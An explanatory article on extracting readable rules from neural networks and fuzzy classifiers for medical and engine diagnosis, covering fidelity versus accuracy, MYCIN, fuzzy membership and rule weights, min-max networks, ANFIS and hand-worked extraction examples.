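# Rule extraction from neural and fuzzy classifiers as explanation in medical and industrial diagnosis

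## What is a diagnostic classifier, and what does it mean to explain it with rules?

A diagnostic classifier is a computer program that assigns a case, such as a patient or a machine, to one of several classes from measurements. The classes might be "heart disease" and "no heart disease", or "healthy compressor" and "degraded compressor". Each measurement is called a feature. Some classifiers consist of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this class", which a doctor or an engineer can read and dispute. Others, especially neural networks, compute the class from hundreds or millions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to derive readable rules from neural networks to explain what the networks do.

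A doctor whose patient has chest pain wants to know whether the heart is diseased, and she has the patient's age, blood pressure, cholesterol and a few other values to go on. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used a popular collection of such records from Cleveland, which holds 13 features for each of 303 patients. An engineer who looks after jet engines has sensor readings instead. Many researchers test their methods on C-MAPSS, a simulation of a turbofan engine that runs until it fails. It supplies 21 sensor channels per engine, which *Grounding Time-Series Foundation Models in Digital Twin Topology for Predictive Maintenance* (2026) describes as temperatures, pressures, rotational speeds and flow rates at various points in the machine. In both settings the features are few and have names, so a doctor or engineer can understand a sentence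 about them.

Diagnosis, in both medicine and industry, means working out what is wrong now, while prognosis means predicting what will happen later. The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, makes the same distinction, between the probability that a condition is present and the probability that an outcome will occur. In engine maintenance, planners need an estimate of an engine's remaining life to decide when to take it off the wing, while mechanics need to know which module is degrading. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) points out that a single figure for remaining life does not identify a component. Engine faults are hard to diagnose because an engine offers fewer independent measurements than it has quantities describing the health of its modules, so different patterns of wear can produce much the same readings.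 About one in six signalled faults ends with mechanics finding nothing wrong.

### Why a network's weights do not read as reasons

A feedforward neural network consists of simple computing units in layers. The first layer holds the features. Each unit in the next layer multiplies each input by a number called its weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is the sigmoid, a soft threshold whose output is near 0 when the sum is very low and near 1 when it is very high. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 and bias −0.5 that receives 0.6 and 0.3 gets the sum 0.4, and its sigmoid output is about 0.6. The results pass to the next layer, and the last layer gives a score for the class. To set the weights, a training program runs cases with known classes through the network, measures the error, works backwards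 through the layers to find how each weight contributed to it, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times.

Craven and Shavlik tried networks with up to 40 hidden units, which sit between the features and the output. A network with 13 features, 20 hidden units and one output unit has 301 parameters, made up of 280 weights and 21 biases. None of these numbers explains a diagnosis on its own. For example, even if the weight from cholesterol to the first hidden unit is positive, higher cholesterol may not move the diagnosis towards disease. The effect also depends on the sign of that unit's weight to the output, on the 19 other hidden units that receive cholesterol, and on whether the patient's other values have already pushed the first unit onto the flat part of its curve, where further changes hardly matter. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*,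 describes the knowledge in a network as "concealed in a large amount of connections".

A model that people cannot read has practical drawbacks besides the missing explanation. Duch, Setiono and Żurada, in *Computational Intelligence Methods for Rule-Based Data Understanding*, warn that a model with about as many parameters as training cases may easily overfit, meaning it fits the accidents of its training data. A classifier with 301 numbers for 303 patients is in that situation. They add that such a model's predictions can be quite unreasonable for cases far from the training data, and that its users have no way to check it there. A person can at least ask whether a written rule makes sense for a 90-year-old patient.

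### Why accuracy alone misleads

Accuracy is the share of cases a model classifies correctly. It is a poor summary for diagnosis because the condition that matters is usually the rare one. If 5 people in 100 have a disease, a program that returns "healthy" for everybody is 95% accurate but detects none of the people who have it.

Two other measures reveal this. Sensitivity is the share of ill cases that the classifier assigns to the ill class, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it assigns to the healthy class. The program that returns "healthy" for everybody has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. Another classifier might flag 4 of the 5 ill people and, by mistake, 10 of the 95 healthy ones. Its sensitivity is 80%, its specificity is 85 out of 95, or about 89%, and its accuracy is only 89%. A doctor would prefer it, even though 10 of its 14 alarms are false. Whether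 that many false alarms are acceptable depends on the consequences of a missed case and of a needless test, which accuracy doesn't take into account.

### Rules inside the model and rules about the model

A rule assigns a case to a class if certain conditions hold. In a crisp rule each condition is either true or false, as in "if the outlet temperature is above 580 and the pressure is below 30, then the compressor is degraded". Each condition confines one feature to an interval, so the rule defines a box in the space of possible measurements, as Duch and colleagues explain, and every case inside the box gets the same class. Boxes can overlap, and one way to classify a case that falls into two of them is to choose the class that is more common among the training cases in the overlap. In a fuzzy rule the conditions use words such as "high", and a measurement can satisfy them to a degree between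 0 and 1.

A global explanation describes the classifier's behaviour on all inputs, for instance as eight rules that together cover every patient. A local explanation gives the reason for the verdict on one case, for example that a patient falls into the disease class because her cholesterol is above one value and her age above another. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 81 methods for deriving crisp rules from networks, 78 of them global and 3 local. Many newer explanation tools are local and use feature attribution instead of rules, giving each feature a score for its contribution to the verdict. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that most of them do not show how the important features combine.

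A larger difference is whether the classifier itself consists of rules. If it does, it classifies a case by applying them, so printing the rules that applied shows the computation. If the classifier is a neural network, rule extraction derives the rules from it after training. Some methods use the network's internal units and others only its inputs and outputs. In the second approach, the researcher runs a set of cases through the network, records the class it gives to each, and fits rules to those classes instead of the true ones. The result is a surrogate, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) defines as a readable model, such as a decision tree or a rule list, trained to approximate a "teacher". The network still classifies the cases, and because the rules are a separate model, they can describe it inaccurately.

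People extract rules for two purposes, which Zhou argues the field long confused. Some want a readable classifier and use the network only to get a good one. They will use the rules and discard the network, so accuracy matters most to them. Others want to keep the network and understand it, so they need rules that reproduce its behaviour, including its mistakes.

### Accuracy and fidelity

The measure for that second purpose is fidelity, the share of cases on which the extracted rules and the classifier give the same class, right or wrong. The network and the rules can have almost the same accuracy and still disagree on many cases, as a small calculation shows.

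Suppose a network and the rules extracted from it sort the same 100 cases into two classes, and the network is right on 90 and the rules on 85. Because there are only two classes, they give the same answer whenever both are wrong. They therefore disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, and the number of disagreements depends on how many of the network's 10 errors are also among the rules' 15.

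| Both wrong | Only the network wrong | Only the rules wrong | Both right | Disagreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 85 | 5 | 95% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 80 | 15 | 85% |
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 75 | 25 | 75% |

They must disagree on at least 5 cases and may disagree on as many as 25. The 5-point gap in accuracy is therefore the minimum possible disagreement, not an estimate of it. If their errors were independent, they would on average share 1.5 errors and disagree on 22 cases, close to the maximum. In general, the disagreement rate lies between the difference and the sum of the two error rates, as long as the sum does not exceed 100%.

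Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proved such a bound for any two competing classifiers. The two conflict on at most twice the error rate of the better one plus the extra error of the other, which gives 2 × 10 + 5 = 25 here. They also found that real classifiers conflict on a large share of the cases the bound allows. On a set of American criminal-justice records, a classifier only 1% less accurate than the best one conflicted with it on over 17% of the people.

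Craven and Shavlik's method, TREPAN, extracts a decision tree, which is a set of rules arranged as successive questions. On the heart data, the network was 84.5% accurate and the tree 81.8%, and they disagreed on 5.9% of cases. On a task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts, the gap in accuracy was almost the same (90.6% against 87.6%), but the network and tree disagreed on 14.3% of cases. These figures imply that the heart tree repeated about nine in ten of its network's errors, while the promoter tree repeated only about four in ten. Someone who used the promoter tree to learn why its network misclassified a sequence would usually find that the tree had classified that sequence correctly.

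High fidelity can mislead for the same reason as high accuracy. In the rare disease example, where the classifier flags 14 people in 100, the rule "everybody is healthy" agrees with it on the other 86, so the rule has 86% fidelity but explains none of the alarms. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, and for this rule it is zero. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which proposes rules for large networks that work on tabular data, therefore requires both an average accuracy gap of at most 3 points and a kappa of at least 0.8 on individual verdicts. The kappa requirement excludes rules that match the network's accuracy but are right on different examples.

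Researchers measure fidelity on a finite set of test cases, so even a high score does not guarantee that the rules agree with the network on every possible input, a much stronger property that only some methods enforce. High fidelity also does not guarantee accurate predictions. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple surrogates to networks that predict a number and found that several matched their network closely but predicted worse than a plain linear model fitted directly to the data.

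### From MYCIN to rule extraction

Diagnostic programs once routinely answered questions about their own reasoning. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections by applying rules gathered from experts. Under Rule 009, for example, if the organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8 on the program's certainty scale, that it is *Neisseria*. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues' revision of their 1977 paper, describes how the program generated its explanations. The team composed all rules from a library of 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a sentence. During a consultation it also kept a history tree of every goal it pursued, the rules it tried for that goal, and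 whether each rule succeeded.

With these two things in place, a physician could question the program about its reasoning. In one printed session, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program prints the goal that the question serves, which is to find the category of the organism. It then lists the conditions already established, including that the organism is Gram-negative and rod-shaped, and shows the rule that needs the answer. If the physician types WHY again, the program prints the next higher goal, which is to identify the organism using its category. Typing HOW shows the rule used to establish a fact. When the physician asks how MYCIN established the Gram stain, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

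According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's developers, added the first of these commands to find faults in the program. It displayed the current rule, and the team then realised that physicians might want the same thing in English. In a survey almost ten years later, 200 physicians ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for such a program. William Clancey, another member of the team, later criticised the rules for leaving out the medical reasons behind them, but nobody doubted that they were the rules MYCIN had used.

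Neural networks learn their weights from examples, so experts no longer had to write rules, but the system no longer had rules to print. Zhou traces rule extraction to the end of the 1980s, when Stephen Gallant used a neural network as the knowledge base of an expert system and added a routine that extracted rules from it to explain its inferences. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed the methods developed by then in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, and warned that networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first method to 1988 and describe many papers in the 1990s, then a decline, perhaps because interest in neural networks had faded, and a recent revival as deep networks made the problem pressing again. Alongside this work on crisp rules, other researchers tried to express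 what a network had learned in fuzzy logic, where a temperature can be partly high.

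## How does a fuzzy classifier reason with words such as low, medium and high?

A crisp rule with the condition "cholesterol above 240" separates patients at 239 and 241, although they hardly differ. Fuzzy logic avoids this abrupt change by letting a condition be partly true. Lotfi Zadeh introduced sets with degrees of membership in 1965. In *The concept of a linguistic variable and its application to approximate reasoning* (1975), he worked out how such sets can give words a meaning.

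A linguistic variable is a feature whose values are words. *Fuzzy logic–based clinical decision support system for the evaluation of renal function* (Improta, Mazzella and colleagues, 2019) uses Zadeh's definition of the term for a program that monitors kidney transplant patients. The definition has five parts: the feature's name, its set of words, the range of possible measurements, a grammar that can form further words such as "very high", and a rule that gives each word its meaning. A word's meaning is a membership function, a curve that assigns every measurement a degree between 0 and 1.

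Real curves can be simple. Mohammadpour, Abedi and colleagues (2015), in *Fuzzy Rule-Based Classification System for Assessing Coronary Artery Disease*, built a classifier for narrowed heart arteries from ten features. Their "normal" applies to degree 1 for cholesterol below 170 and falls in a straight line to 0 at 200. "Borderline" rises from 0 at 170 to 1 at 200, stays at 1 until 225 and falls to 0 at 250, while "high" rises from 0 at 225 to 1 at 250. A cholesterol of 240 is borderline to degree (250 − 240) / 25 = 0.4 and high to degree 0.6. At 241 the degrees are 0.36 and 0.64, so a small change in the measurement causes only a small change in the description.

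The 0.6 expresses how well the word "high" fits the laboratory's measurement of 240. These degrees are not probabilities, because the measurement itself is not in doubt.

Mohammadpour and colleagues took their curves from the medical literature. Improta and colleagues used thresholds from the nephrologists at their hospital and agreed with them how far neighbouring words should overlap. Developers without an expert often rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1 and space the words evenly. For K words, Ishibuchi, Nozaki and colleagues (1995), in *Selecting Fuzzy If-Then Rules for Classification Problems Using Genetic Algorithms*, use triangles:

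degree = max(1 − (K − 1) × |x − a|, 0), where a is the centre of the word.

With five words (very low, low, medium, high and very high), the curves are centred at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and a measurement of 0.3 belongs to "low" with degree 0.8 and to "medium" with degree 0.2. A training program can also move the curves to fit the data, but "medium" may then no longer match what a doctor means by it.

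### From degrees to a verdict

The following example is invented. A patient has a glucose of 130 and a body mass index of 31. Suppose that "medium" glucose falls from 1 at 110 to 0 at 160 while "high" rises over the same stretch, and that a "high" index starts at 25 and applies fully from 35. Then the patient's glucose is medium to 0.6 and high to 0.4, and the index is high to 0.6. The classifier has two rules:

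- Rule 1: if glucose is high and body mass index is high, then ill (weight 0.9).
- Rule 2: if glucose is medium, then healthy (weight 0.5).

For each rule, the program first combines the degrees to which the patient meets the conditions into one number, the firing strength. To compute "and", it usually takes the smallest degree or multiplies the degrees. It then multiplies the firing strength by the rule weight and assigns the patient the class of the rule with the highest result.

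| "And" computed as | Weights | Score of rule 1 (ill) | Score of rule 2 (healthy) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Yes | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | Ill |
| Product | Yes | 0.24 × 0.9 = 0.216 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | Healthy |
| Minimum | No | 0.4 | 0.6 | Healthy |
| Product | No | 0.24 | 0.6 | Healthy |

The text of the rules is the same in all four rows, so a doctor who reads only the text cannot work out the verdict for this patient. She also needs the curves, the weights and the operator for "and".

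Designers differ over the operator that combines a rule's conditions. Improta and colleagues use the minimum, whereas Mohammadpour and colleagues use the product. The minimum depends only on the condition that fits worst. The product falls with every condition that is not fully met, so it penalises long rules. If ten conditions each hold to degree 0.8, the minimum is 0.8 but the product is about 0.11, so a short rule will often score higher than a long one that describes the patient better. Mathematicians have defined many other operators with the basic properties of "and", known as T-norms, but Duch and colleagues warn that rules built on the more sophisticated ones are hard to grasp intuitively.

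Some classifiers choose the final class by a weighted vote, adding up the scores of all rules for each class instead of picking the single highest-scoring rule. Two rules for "healthy" with scores of 0.30 and 0.10 then beat one rule for "ill" with 0.36. Ishibuchi and Yamamoto (2005), in *Rule Weight Specification in Fuzzy Rule-Based Classification Systems*, found the vote more accurate in many of their tests but preferred the single winner for explanation, because one rule then determines each verdict. Their single-winner method leaves a case unclassified if no rule fires or if rules for different classes tie for first place. This is useful in diagnosis because the doctor can see that the rules do not settle the patient's case.

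In some fuzzy systems the conclusion of a rule is also a word. The kidney program of Improta and colleagues, for example, estimates the level of protein in the urine. Each rule cuts off the curve of its output word at the rule's firing strength. The program then merges the clipped curves and takes the centre of gravity of the merged shape as its estimate. Classifiers do not need this conversion to a number because a class has no intermediate values.

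### Where the rule weights come from

Most methods derive the weight from the rule's confidence, which measures how far the training cases that satisfy the conditions also belong to the class in the conclusion:

confidence = (sum of firing strengths over the training cases of the rule's class) / (sum of firing strengths over all training cases).

For example, suppose a rule for "ill" fires at 0.8 and 0.6 for two ill patients and at 0.4 and 0.2 for two healthy ones. Its confidence is 1.4 / 2.0 = 0.7. To choose a rule's conclusion, the program computes the confidence of "ill" and of "healthy" for the given conditions and takes the class with the higher value.

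Ishibuchi and Yamamoto used a small artificial problem to show that a rule's confidence works badly as its weight when a single winning rule decides the class. The problem has one feature, running from −2 to 2 and described by five evenly spaced words. Cases up to 0.05 belong to class 1 and the rest to class 2. The middle word, centred on 0, covers cases from both classes, so its rule has a confidence of only 0.549 for class 1. The rule for the next word up has a confidence of 0.999 for class 2. Without weights, the classifier places the border between the classes at 0.5, where the two words' curves cross. Using confidence as the weight moves the border only to 0.355. If the weight is instead the confidence of the winning class minus that of the other class, the middle rule's weight falls to 0.098 and the border moves to 0.089, close to the true border of 0.05.

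The improvement makes the rules harder to interpret. The middle rule still states "if x is medium, then class 1". But a case at 0.1 is medium to degree 0.9, and the classifier puts it in class 2, because 0.9 × 0.098 is less than 0.1 × 0.998. Ishibuchi and Yamamoto note that multiplying by a weight is equivalent to lowering the curves of the words in that rule. They leave the curves unchanged because adjusting them may make the rules harder to understand, but the weight has the same effect without appearing in the rule's wording.

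How much the weights matter depends on the data. On a set of three kinds of wine, all the weighting schemes performed about equally. On a set of six types of glass fragments, the best scheme classified 67.8% of cases correctly with 12 rules, compared with 45.3% without weights. Much of that gap arose because the best scheme also discarded rules whose confidence was below one half. When Ishibuchi and Yamamoto gave every scheme the same 12 rules, the unweighted version reached 61.2%.

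Other methods learn the weights by trial and error. Nozaki, Ishibuchi and Tanaka (1996) lower a rule's weight each time it misclassifies a training case and raise it each time it is right. In the version that Mohammadpour and colleagues use, an error reduces the weight by a fixed fraction, and a success raises it by the same fraction of the difference between the weight and 1. With a fraction of one tenth, two errors in a row would lower the weight of rule 1 in the glucose example from 0.9 to 0.81 and then to 0.729. Its score under the minimum would fall from 0.36 to 0.29, just below the 0.30 of rule 2, and the patient would be classified as healthy instead of ill. A list of the rules without their weights would not show this change to rule 1.

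### How a program finds the rules

Experts can write fuzzy rules by hand, as the nephrologists in Naples helped to do. The simplest way to learn them from data is a full grid, with one rule for every combination of words. Two features with five words each give 25 rules, which fit in a table on one page. The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so nine features with three words each give 3⁹ = 19,683 rules.

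The heart classifier of Mohammadpour and colleagues describes six features with three or four words each and another four as yes or no, which makes 20,736 combinations for a study of 115 patients. Most combinations match no patient, but because the words overlap, a single patient can partly match dozens of neighbouring combinations, and the program generated 545 rules. Experts then cut these to 144, which is still more than the number of patients, and accuracy hardly changed (92.4% before, 92.8% after). The rules printed in the paper have ten conditions each.

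Rules can be shortened with a "don't care" condition, an extra word with degree 1 for every measurement, so that the feature drops out of the rule. Adding this word increases the number of possible rules to 4⁹ = 262,144 for nine features, but only 2,619 of them have between one and three conditions. Ishibuchi and Yamamoto generate only rules of at most three conditions, rank them within each class by confidence times coverage, and keep the first few.

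Clustering avoids the grid by finding groups of similar cases and making one rule per group, so the number of rules depends on the number of groups instead of the number of combinations. de Campos Souza and Lughofer (2020), in *Identification of Heart Sounds with an Interpretable Evolving Fuzzy Neural Network*, use this method on recordings of heart murmurs, partly to avoid exponential growth in the number of rules. The value of a group's centre on each feature becomes the peak of a bell-shaped curve for that feature, and the group's curves together form the conditions of its rule. A drawback is that each rule has its own curves, so "medium" may mean something slightly different in two rules.

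Genetic algorithms search the possible rules by imitating evolution. A program generates random candidate solutions, scores them, combines parts of the better ones, changes a few elements at random, and repeats. Ishibuchi, Nozaki and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with two features. They laid five grids over it, from 2 × 2 up to 6 × 6 words, which gave 90 rules. Sixteen had no usable conclusion, and the remaining 74 can form about 1.9 × 10²² different rule sets. Each candidate set gained 10 points for every correctly classified training case and lost 1 point for every rule. After 1,000 generations, the best set had five rules and classified all the training cases correctly. This was a toy problem, and accuracy on training cases is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones, but five rules are few enough for a person to examine one by one, unlike 90.

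With more features, candidate rules need a compact code. *Hybridization of Fuzzy GBML Approaches for Pattern Classification Problems* (Ishibuchi, Yamamoto and Nakashima, 2005) offers 14 words of different coarseness plus "don't care" for every feature. Each rule is a string with one symbol per feature, where zero means "don't care". The 13 features of the wine data allow about 2 × 10¹⁵ such strings. In the Michigan approach, each individual in the population is a single rule, scored by the number of cases it wins and classifies correctly. In the Pittsburgh approach, each individual is a whole rule set. The first finds good single rules quickly, and the second optimises the whole set, which is what the user wants. The hybrid of the two searched better than either alone. When the current rules fail on a training case, the hybrid also writes a new rule from words that fit that case and replaces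 some of its conditions at random with "don't care", a shortcut that makes sense for diagnosis.

A fuzzy classifier can be more complicated than its number of rules suggests. It assigns each case to exactly one class, so the borders between classes are sharp, and *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2025) shows how to rewrite it as crisp rules with the same borders. In an example with three classes and two features, the fuzzy rules are "if X1 is low, then class 0", "if X2 is high, then class 1" and "if X1 is high, then class 2". Wherever two rules fire together, the crisp version has to state which is stronger, and the three rules become six. Some of the six compare the degree of one word with that of another, so their borders are slanted and no longer form boxes. In the worst case, N fuzzy rules become N × 2^(N−1) crisp ones, or 5,120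 for ten rules. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues expect far fewer in practice, and propose the number of crisp rules as a measure for comparing fuzzy classifiers that use different curves.

### Fuzzy min-max networks

A neuro-fuzzy network is trained from data, and a reader can interpret its units as fuzzy rules. *Neuro-fuzzy rule generation* (2000), a survey of the field, reports that the rules are more refined when the developers first build some crude expert knowledge into the network. *Fuzzy min-max neural networks. I. Classification* (Simpson, 1992) introduced the fuzzy min-max network, which starts with no rules and covers the training cases of each class with boxes. Training takes only one pass through the data.

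The network has three layers. The first holds the features, scaled from 0 to 1. Each unit in the second layer is a box, stored as two corners. The min point holds the box's lowest value on each feature, and the max point holds its highest. Each unit in the third layer is a class, and its output is the highest membership among its boxes. One box therefore determines each classification, as a single winning rule does.

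A case inside a box has membership 1. For a case outside it, Simpson's formula measures how far the case lies beyond the edge on each feature, multiplies that distance by a sensitivity γ and caps the result at 1. Call this the shortfall. With n features,

membership = 1 − (sum of the shortfalls) / 2n.

The point (0.5, 0.7) lies 0.1 beyond the box [0.2, 0.4] by [0.5, 0.6] on both features. With γ = 4, the shortfall is 0.4 on each feature, so the membership is 1 − 0.8 / 4 = 0.8.

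Averaging makes this a poor "and". A case that completely fails one of n conditions loses only 1/(2n), so with 13 features it keeps a membership of about 0.96. A doctor who reads the box as "blood pressure in this range and cholesterol in that range" would not expect a patient with the wrong cholesterol to match so well. Gabrys and Bargiela's later version of the network takes the lowest value over the features instead, which gives such a patient a membership of 0. *Dynamic Ensemble Selection Using Fuzzy Hyperboxes* (2022) describes a problem with the minimum at the corners of a box, where a point 0.1 beyond the box on two features gets the same membership as a point 0.1 beyond it on one.

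**Expansion.** During training, the program takes one case at a time. If a box of the right class already contains the case, nothing changes. Otherwise the program takes the box of that class with the highest membership and enlarges it to include the case, provided that the widths of the enlarged box, summed over the n features, do not exceed n × θ, where θ is a size limit set by the user. Suppose θ is 0.3 in the example, so that the limit is 0.6. To include the point (0.5, 0.7), the box must become [0.2, 0.5] by [0.5, 0.7]. Its widths, 0.3 and 0.2, add up to 0.5, so the box grows. With θ = 0.2 the limit would be 0.4 and the box could not grow. The program would then try the next box of the class and, if none could grow, create a new box containing only this point.

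The limit θ controls how detailed the rules are. A larger θ gives fewer, bigger boxes, and at zero every distinct training case has its own box. The boxes also depend on the order of the cases, because early cases determine where boxes begin.

**Contraction.** Only boxes of the same class may overlap, so after every expansion the program compares the enlarged box with the boxes of the other classes. Two boxes overlap only if their ranges overlap on every feature. If they do, the program finds the feature with the smallest overlap and moves both edges to the middle of it, leaving the other features unchanged. Suppose a box of another class covers [0.45, 0.7] by [0.4, 0.65]. It did not overlap the old box, but it overlaps the enlarged one by 0.05 on the first feature and by 0.15 on the second. The program therefore moves both edges on the first feature to 0.475. The boxes are now [0.2, 0.475]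 by [0.5, 0.7] and [0.475, 0.7] by [0.4, 0.65].

The point (0.5, 0.7), which caused the expansion, now lies outside its own box. The network still classifies it correctly, but narrowly, with a membership of 0.975 in its own box against 0.95 in the other box. In other cases, contraction makes the network misclassify a training case it had just learned.

A box is a rule, such as "if feature 1 is between 0.2 and 0.5 and feature 2 is between 0.5 and 0.7, then this class". To make the rule easier to read, developers round each edge of the box to the nearest word. With five evenly spaced words, 0.2 becomes low (0.25), 0.5 becomes medium, and 0.7 becomes high (0.75). The rule then reads "if feature 1 is low to medium and feature 2 is medium to high, then this class".

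Rounding changes which cases the rule covers. If "low" and "medium" stand for their centres, the first condition means 0.25 to 0.5, so the point (0.22, 0.6) is inside the box but does not satisfy the worded rule. If the reader also rounds the measurement, 0.22 counts as low and every point in the box satisfies the worded rule. But so do some points outside the box, such as (0.6, 0.4), which is medium on both features although both values fall outside its limits.

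Rounding can also bring back the overlap that contraction removed. The rival box, [0.475, 0.7] by [0.4, 0.65], becomes "medium to high and medium to high". A case that is medium on both features then satisfies two rules for different classes. The network assigns that case to a single class, but the worded rules do not determine which one.

The other difficulty is the length of the rule set, because each box gives a rule with a condition on every feature, and a small θ gives many boxes. *A modified fuzzy min-max neural network with a genetic-algorithm-based rule extractor* (2010) adds a second stage in which a genetic algorithm replaces as many conditions as it can with "don't care". Its tests covered five benchmark problems and a real medical diagnosis task. Some of the same researchers had earlier tried a modified network on sensor readings from a power plant.

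### Fuzzy ARTMAP and ANFIS

Fuzzy ARTMAP, which Gail Carpenter, Stephen Grossberg and colleagues published in the same year as Simpson's network, also learns boxes that grow case by case. The summed width of a box may not exceed n × (1 − vigilance), where vigilance is an adjustable parameter, so a vigilance of 0.7 sets the same limit of 0.6 as θ = 0.3 does above. Unlike Simpson's network, Fuzzy ARTMAP never shrinks a box, even when classes conflict. If the best-matching box belongs to the wrong class, the program raises the vigilance just enough to rule that box out for this case, then searches for another or creates a new one. Boxes of different classes may therefore overlap, and a case in the overlap usually goes to the smaller box. The network keeps everything it has learned, but its rules can contradict each other when written out.

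Jyh-Shing Roger Jang presented ANFIS, the adaptive network-based fuzzy inference system, in 1993. It starts with a fixed list of rules and a set of words for each feature. Each word has a smooth curve that gives the degree to which a value fits it. The rules conclude with formulas instead of classes, as in "if x is low and y is high, then the output is 2x − 0.5y + 1". The network multiplies the degrees of fit in each rule to get its firing strength, then averages the rules' outputs, weighted by these strengths. For a diagnosis, the developer compares the average with a threshold. Training alternates between two steps. With the curves fixed, a least-squares calculation gives the best formulas. With the formulas fixed, the program adjusts the curves slightly to reduce the error.

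Smooth curves and formulas let a few rules fit the data closely, but the rules are harder to read because every rule contributes to every classification and each rule's conclusion is a weighted sum of measurements. A full grid, with a rule for every combination of words, is also impractical. With nine features and three words each, it would have 19,683 rules, and their formulas alone would need 196,830 numbers. Developers therefore reduce the number of features or cluster the cases first.

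A trained fuzzy classifier may not use its rules as a reader would expect. *HyperANFIS* (2026), which proposes a variant of ANFIS based on hyperbolic geometry, examined a classical ANFIS trained on a standard set of breast tumour records. One rule was the strongest for 43% of the validation cases and the next most frequent for only 10.5%, and training had put the centres of some rules in clearly wrong places. The uneven use is not itself a fault, since most tumours in that set are benign and could share a rule. The misplaced centres are more serious, because a doctor who read those rules would learn something false about the tumours.

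### When a neural network is a fuzzy system

For two kinds of network, mathematicians have proved that the network already is a set of fuzzy rules, with no approximation. The first kind is the radial basis function network. Each of its hidden units stores a centre, which is a point in the space of measurements, and responds more strongly the closer a case lies to it. The response follows a bell-shaped Gaussian curve of the distance. Jang and Chuen-Tsai Sun showed in 1993 that such a network computes the same function as a fuzzy system under five conditions:

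- there are as many hidden units as rules;
- the conclusion of each rule is a constant;
- the membership functions are Gaussian and, within one rule, all have the same width;
- "and" means the product;
- both systems combine their rules in the same way, either by a weighted sum or by a weighted average.

The proof uses the fact that the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. The squared distance to the centre is a sum with one term per feature, so a unit's bell around the centre (c₁, c₂) equals the product of a bell around c₁ and a bell around c₂. This gives the rule "if x₁ is near c₁ and x₂ is near c₂". The equivalence fails if the fuzzy system uses the minimum instead of the product. It also fails if the words have triangular curves, although Duch and colleagues point out that triangles approximate Gaussian curves. The theorem also doesn't require the units to share words.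 A network with 20 hidden units and 13 features has 260 separate bells, and a reader would have to decide which of them to call "high".

The second result covers sigmoid networks, whose weights are hard to interpret. José Manuel Benítez, Juan Luis Castro and Ignacio Requena proved in 1997 that a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and linear outputs is equivalent to a fuzzy system that adds up the conclusions of its rules. Each hidden unit becomes one rule for each output. If a feature has weight 2, its condition is "x is greater than approximately 1.1", because the sigmoid reaches 0.9 when the weighted input is about 2.2.

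Making the equality exact required replacing "and" with a new operator, the interactive-or, which matches no everyday word for joining conditions. It combines two degrees a and b into ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)). Two degrees of 0.9 reinforce each other to give about 0.99, degrees of 0.9 and 0.1 cancel to 0.5, and a degree of 0.5 leaves the other unchanged.

The unit from the earlier example, with weights 2 and −1, bias −0.5 and inputs 0.6 and 0.3, illustrates this result. The first input satisfies its condition to degree 0.77 and the second to degree 0.43, the bias contributes 0.38, and the interactive-or of the three is 0.6, which equals the unit's output. But the conditions read "feature 1 is greater than approximately 1.1" and "feature 2 is less than approximately −2.2". If both features run from 0 to 1, no case reaches either value, so the rule gives an engineer no threshold to check against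 a real machine, even though it reproduces the unit exactly.

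## How are rules extracted from a trained neural network?

Translating a network exactly into rules can produce conditions that no real case meets, as happened with the sigmoid unit in the last section. Rule extraction methods instead look for conditions on the features, such as "glucose above 140", that predict the network's output. To get such rules, most methods allow some disagreement with the network.

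Andrews and colleagues proposed a taxonomy of rule extraction methods in 1995 that researchers still use. Its best-known part groups methods by how much they use the network's internal information. A decompositional method extracts rules for each hidden and output unit, then combines them into rules that lead from the features to the class. A pedagogical method fits a surrogate model to the network's outputs alone. An eclectic method uses some internal information, for instance to identify which features matter, but its rules go directly from features to class.

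### One unit, worked by hand

For example, a unit might have four yes/no inputs a, b, c and d, which count as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Their weights are 5, 4, 3 and −1, and the unit fires when the weighted sum exceeds 6.5. A rule for this unit must name conditions that make it fire whatever the other inputs are. Testing a candidate rule means setting each input it leaves out to the value that lowers the sum, which is "no" for a, b and c and "yes" for d.

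| Conditions | Lowest possible sum | Does the unit always fire? |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5 − 1 = 4 | No |
| a and b | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 | Yes |
| a and c | 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 | Yes |
| b and c | 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 | No |
| b and c and not d | 4 + 3 = 7 | Yes |

The exact rules are therefore "a and b", "a and c", and "b and c and not d". Together they match the unit's output on all 16 possible input patterns, 7 of which make it fire.

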